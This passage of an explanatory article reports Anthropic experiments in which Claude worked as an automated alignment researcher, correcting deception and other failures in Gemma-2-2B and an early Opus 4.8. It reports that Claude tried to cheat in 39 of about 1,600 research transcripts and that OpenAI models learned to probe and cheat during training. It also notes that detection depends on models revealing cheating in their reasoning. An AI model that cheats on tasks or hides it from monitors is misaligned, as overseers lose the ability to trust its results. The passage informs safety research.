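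Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it averaged 85%, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The conditions favoured Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

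The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not used during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

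This is better evidence for correcting misalignment by trial and error than any of the classifier results, because Claude changed the model's own behaviour and the changes carried over to new tests. It also suggests that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, which Leike's plan for automated alignment research may eventually require.

However, the researchers' assistant, Claude, sometimes tried to cheat. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's research and found attempts in 39 (2.4%). The company thinks it caught most of these attempts because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal cheating in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

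Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. OpenAI found that its models learned to probe and cheat during that kind of training, and Zhang and colleagues found that further training weakens refusals. A correction made early might therefore not last.

The method also needs a test that measures the failure, and some failures are too rare or too new for a test to exist yet. Anthropic began testing models on hacking exercises that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope only after the July incidents. Before then, an automated researcher would have had no score to improve.
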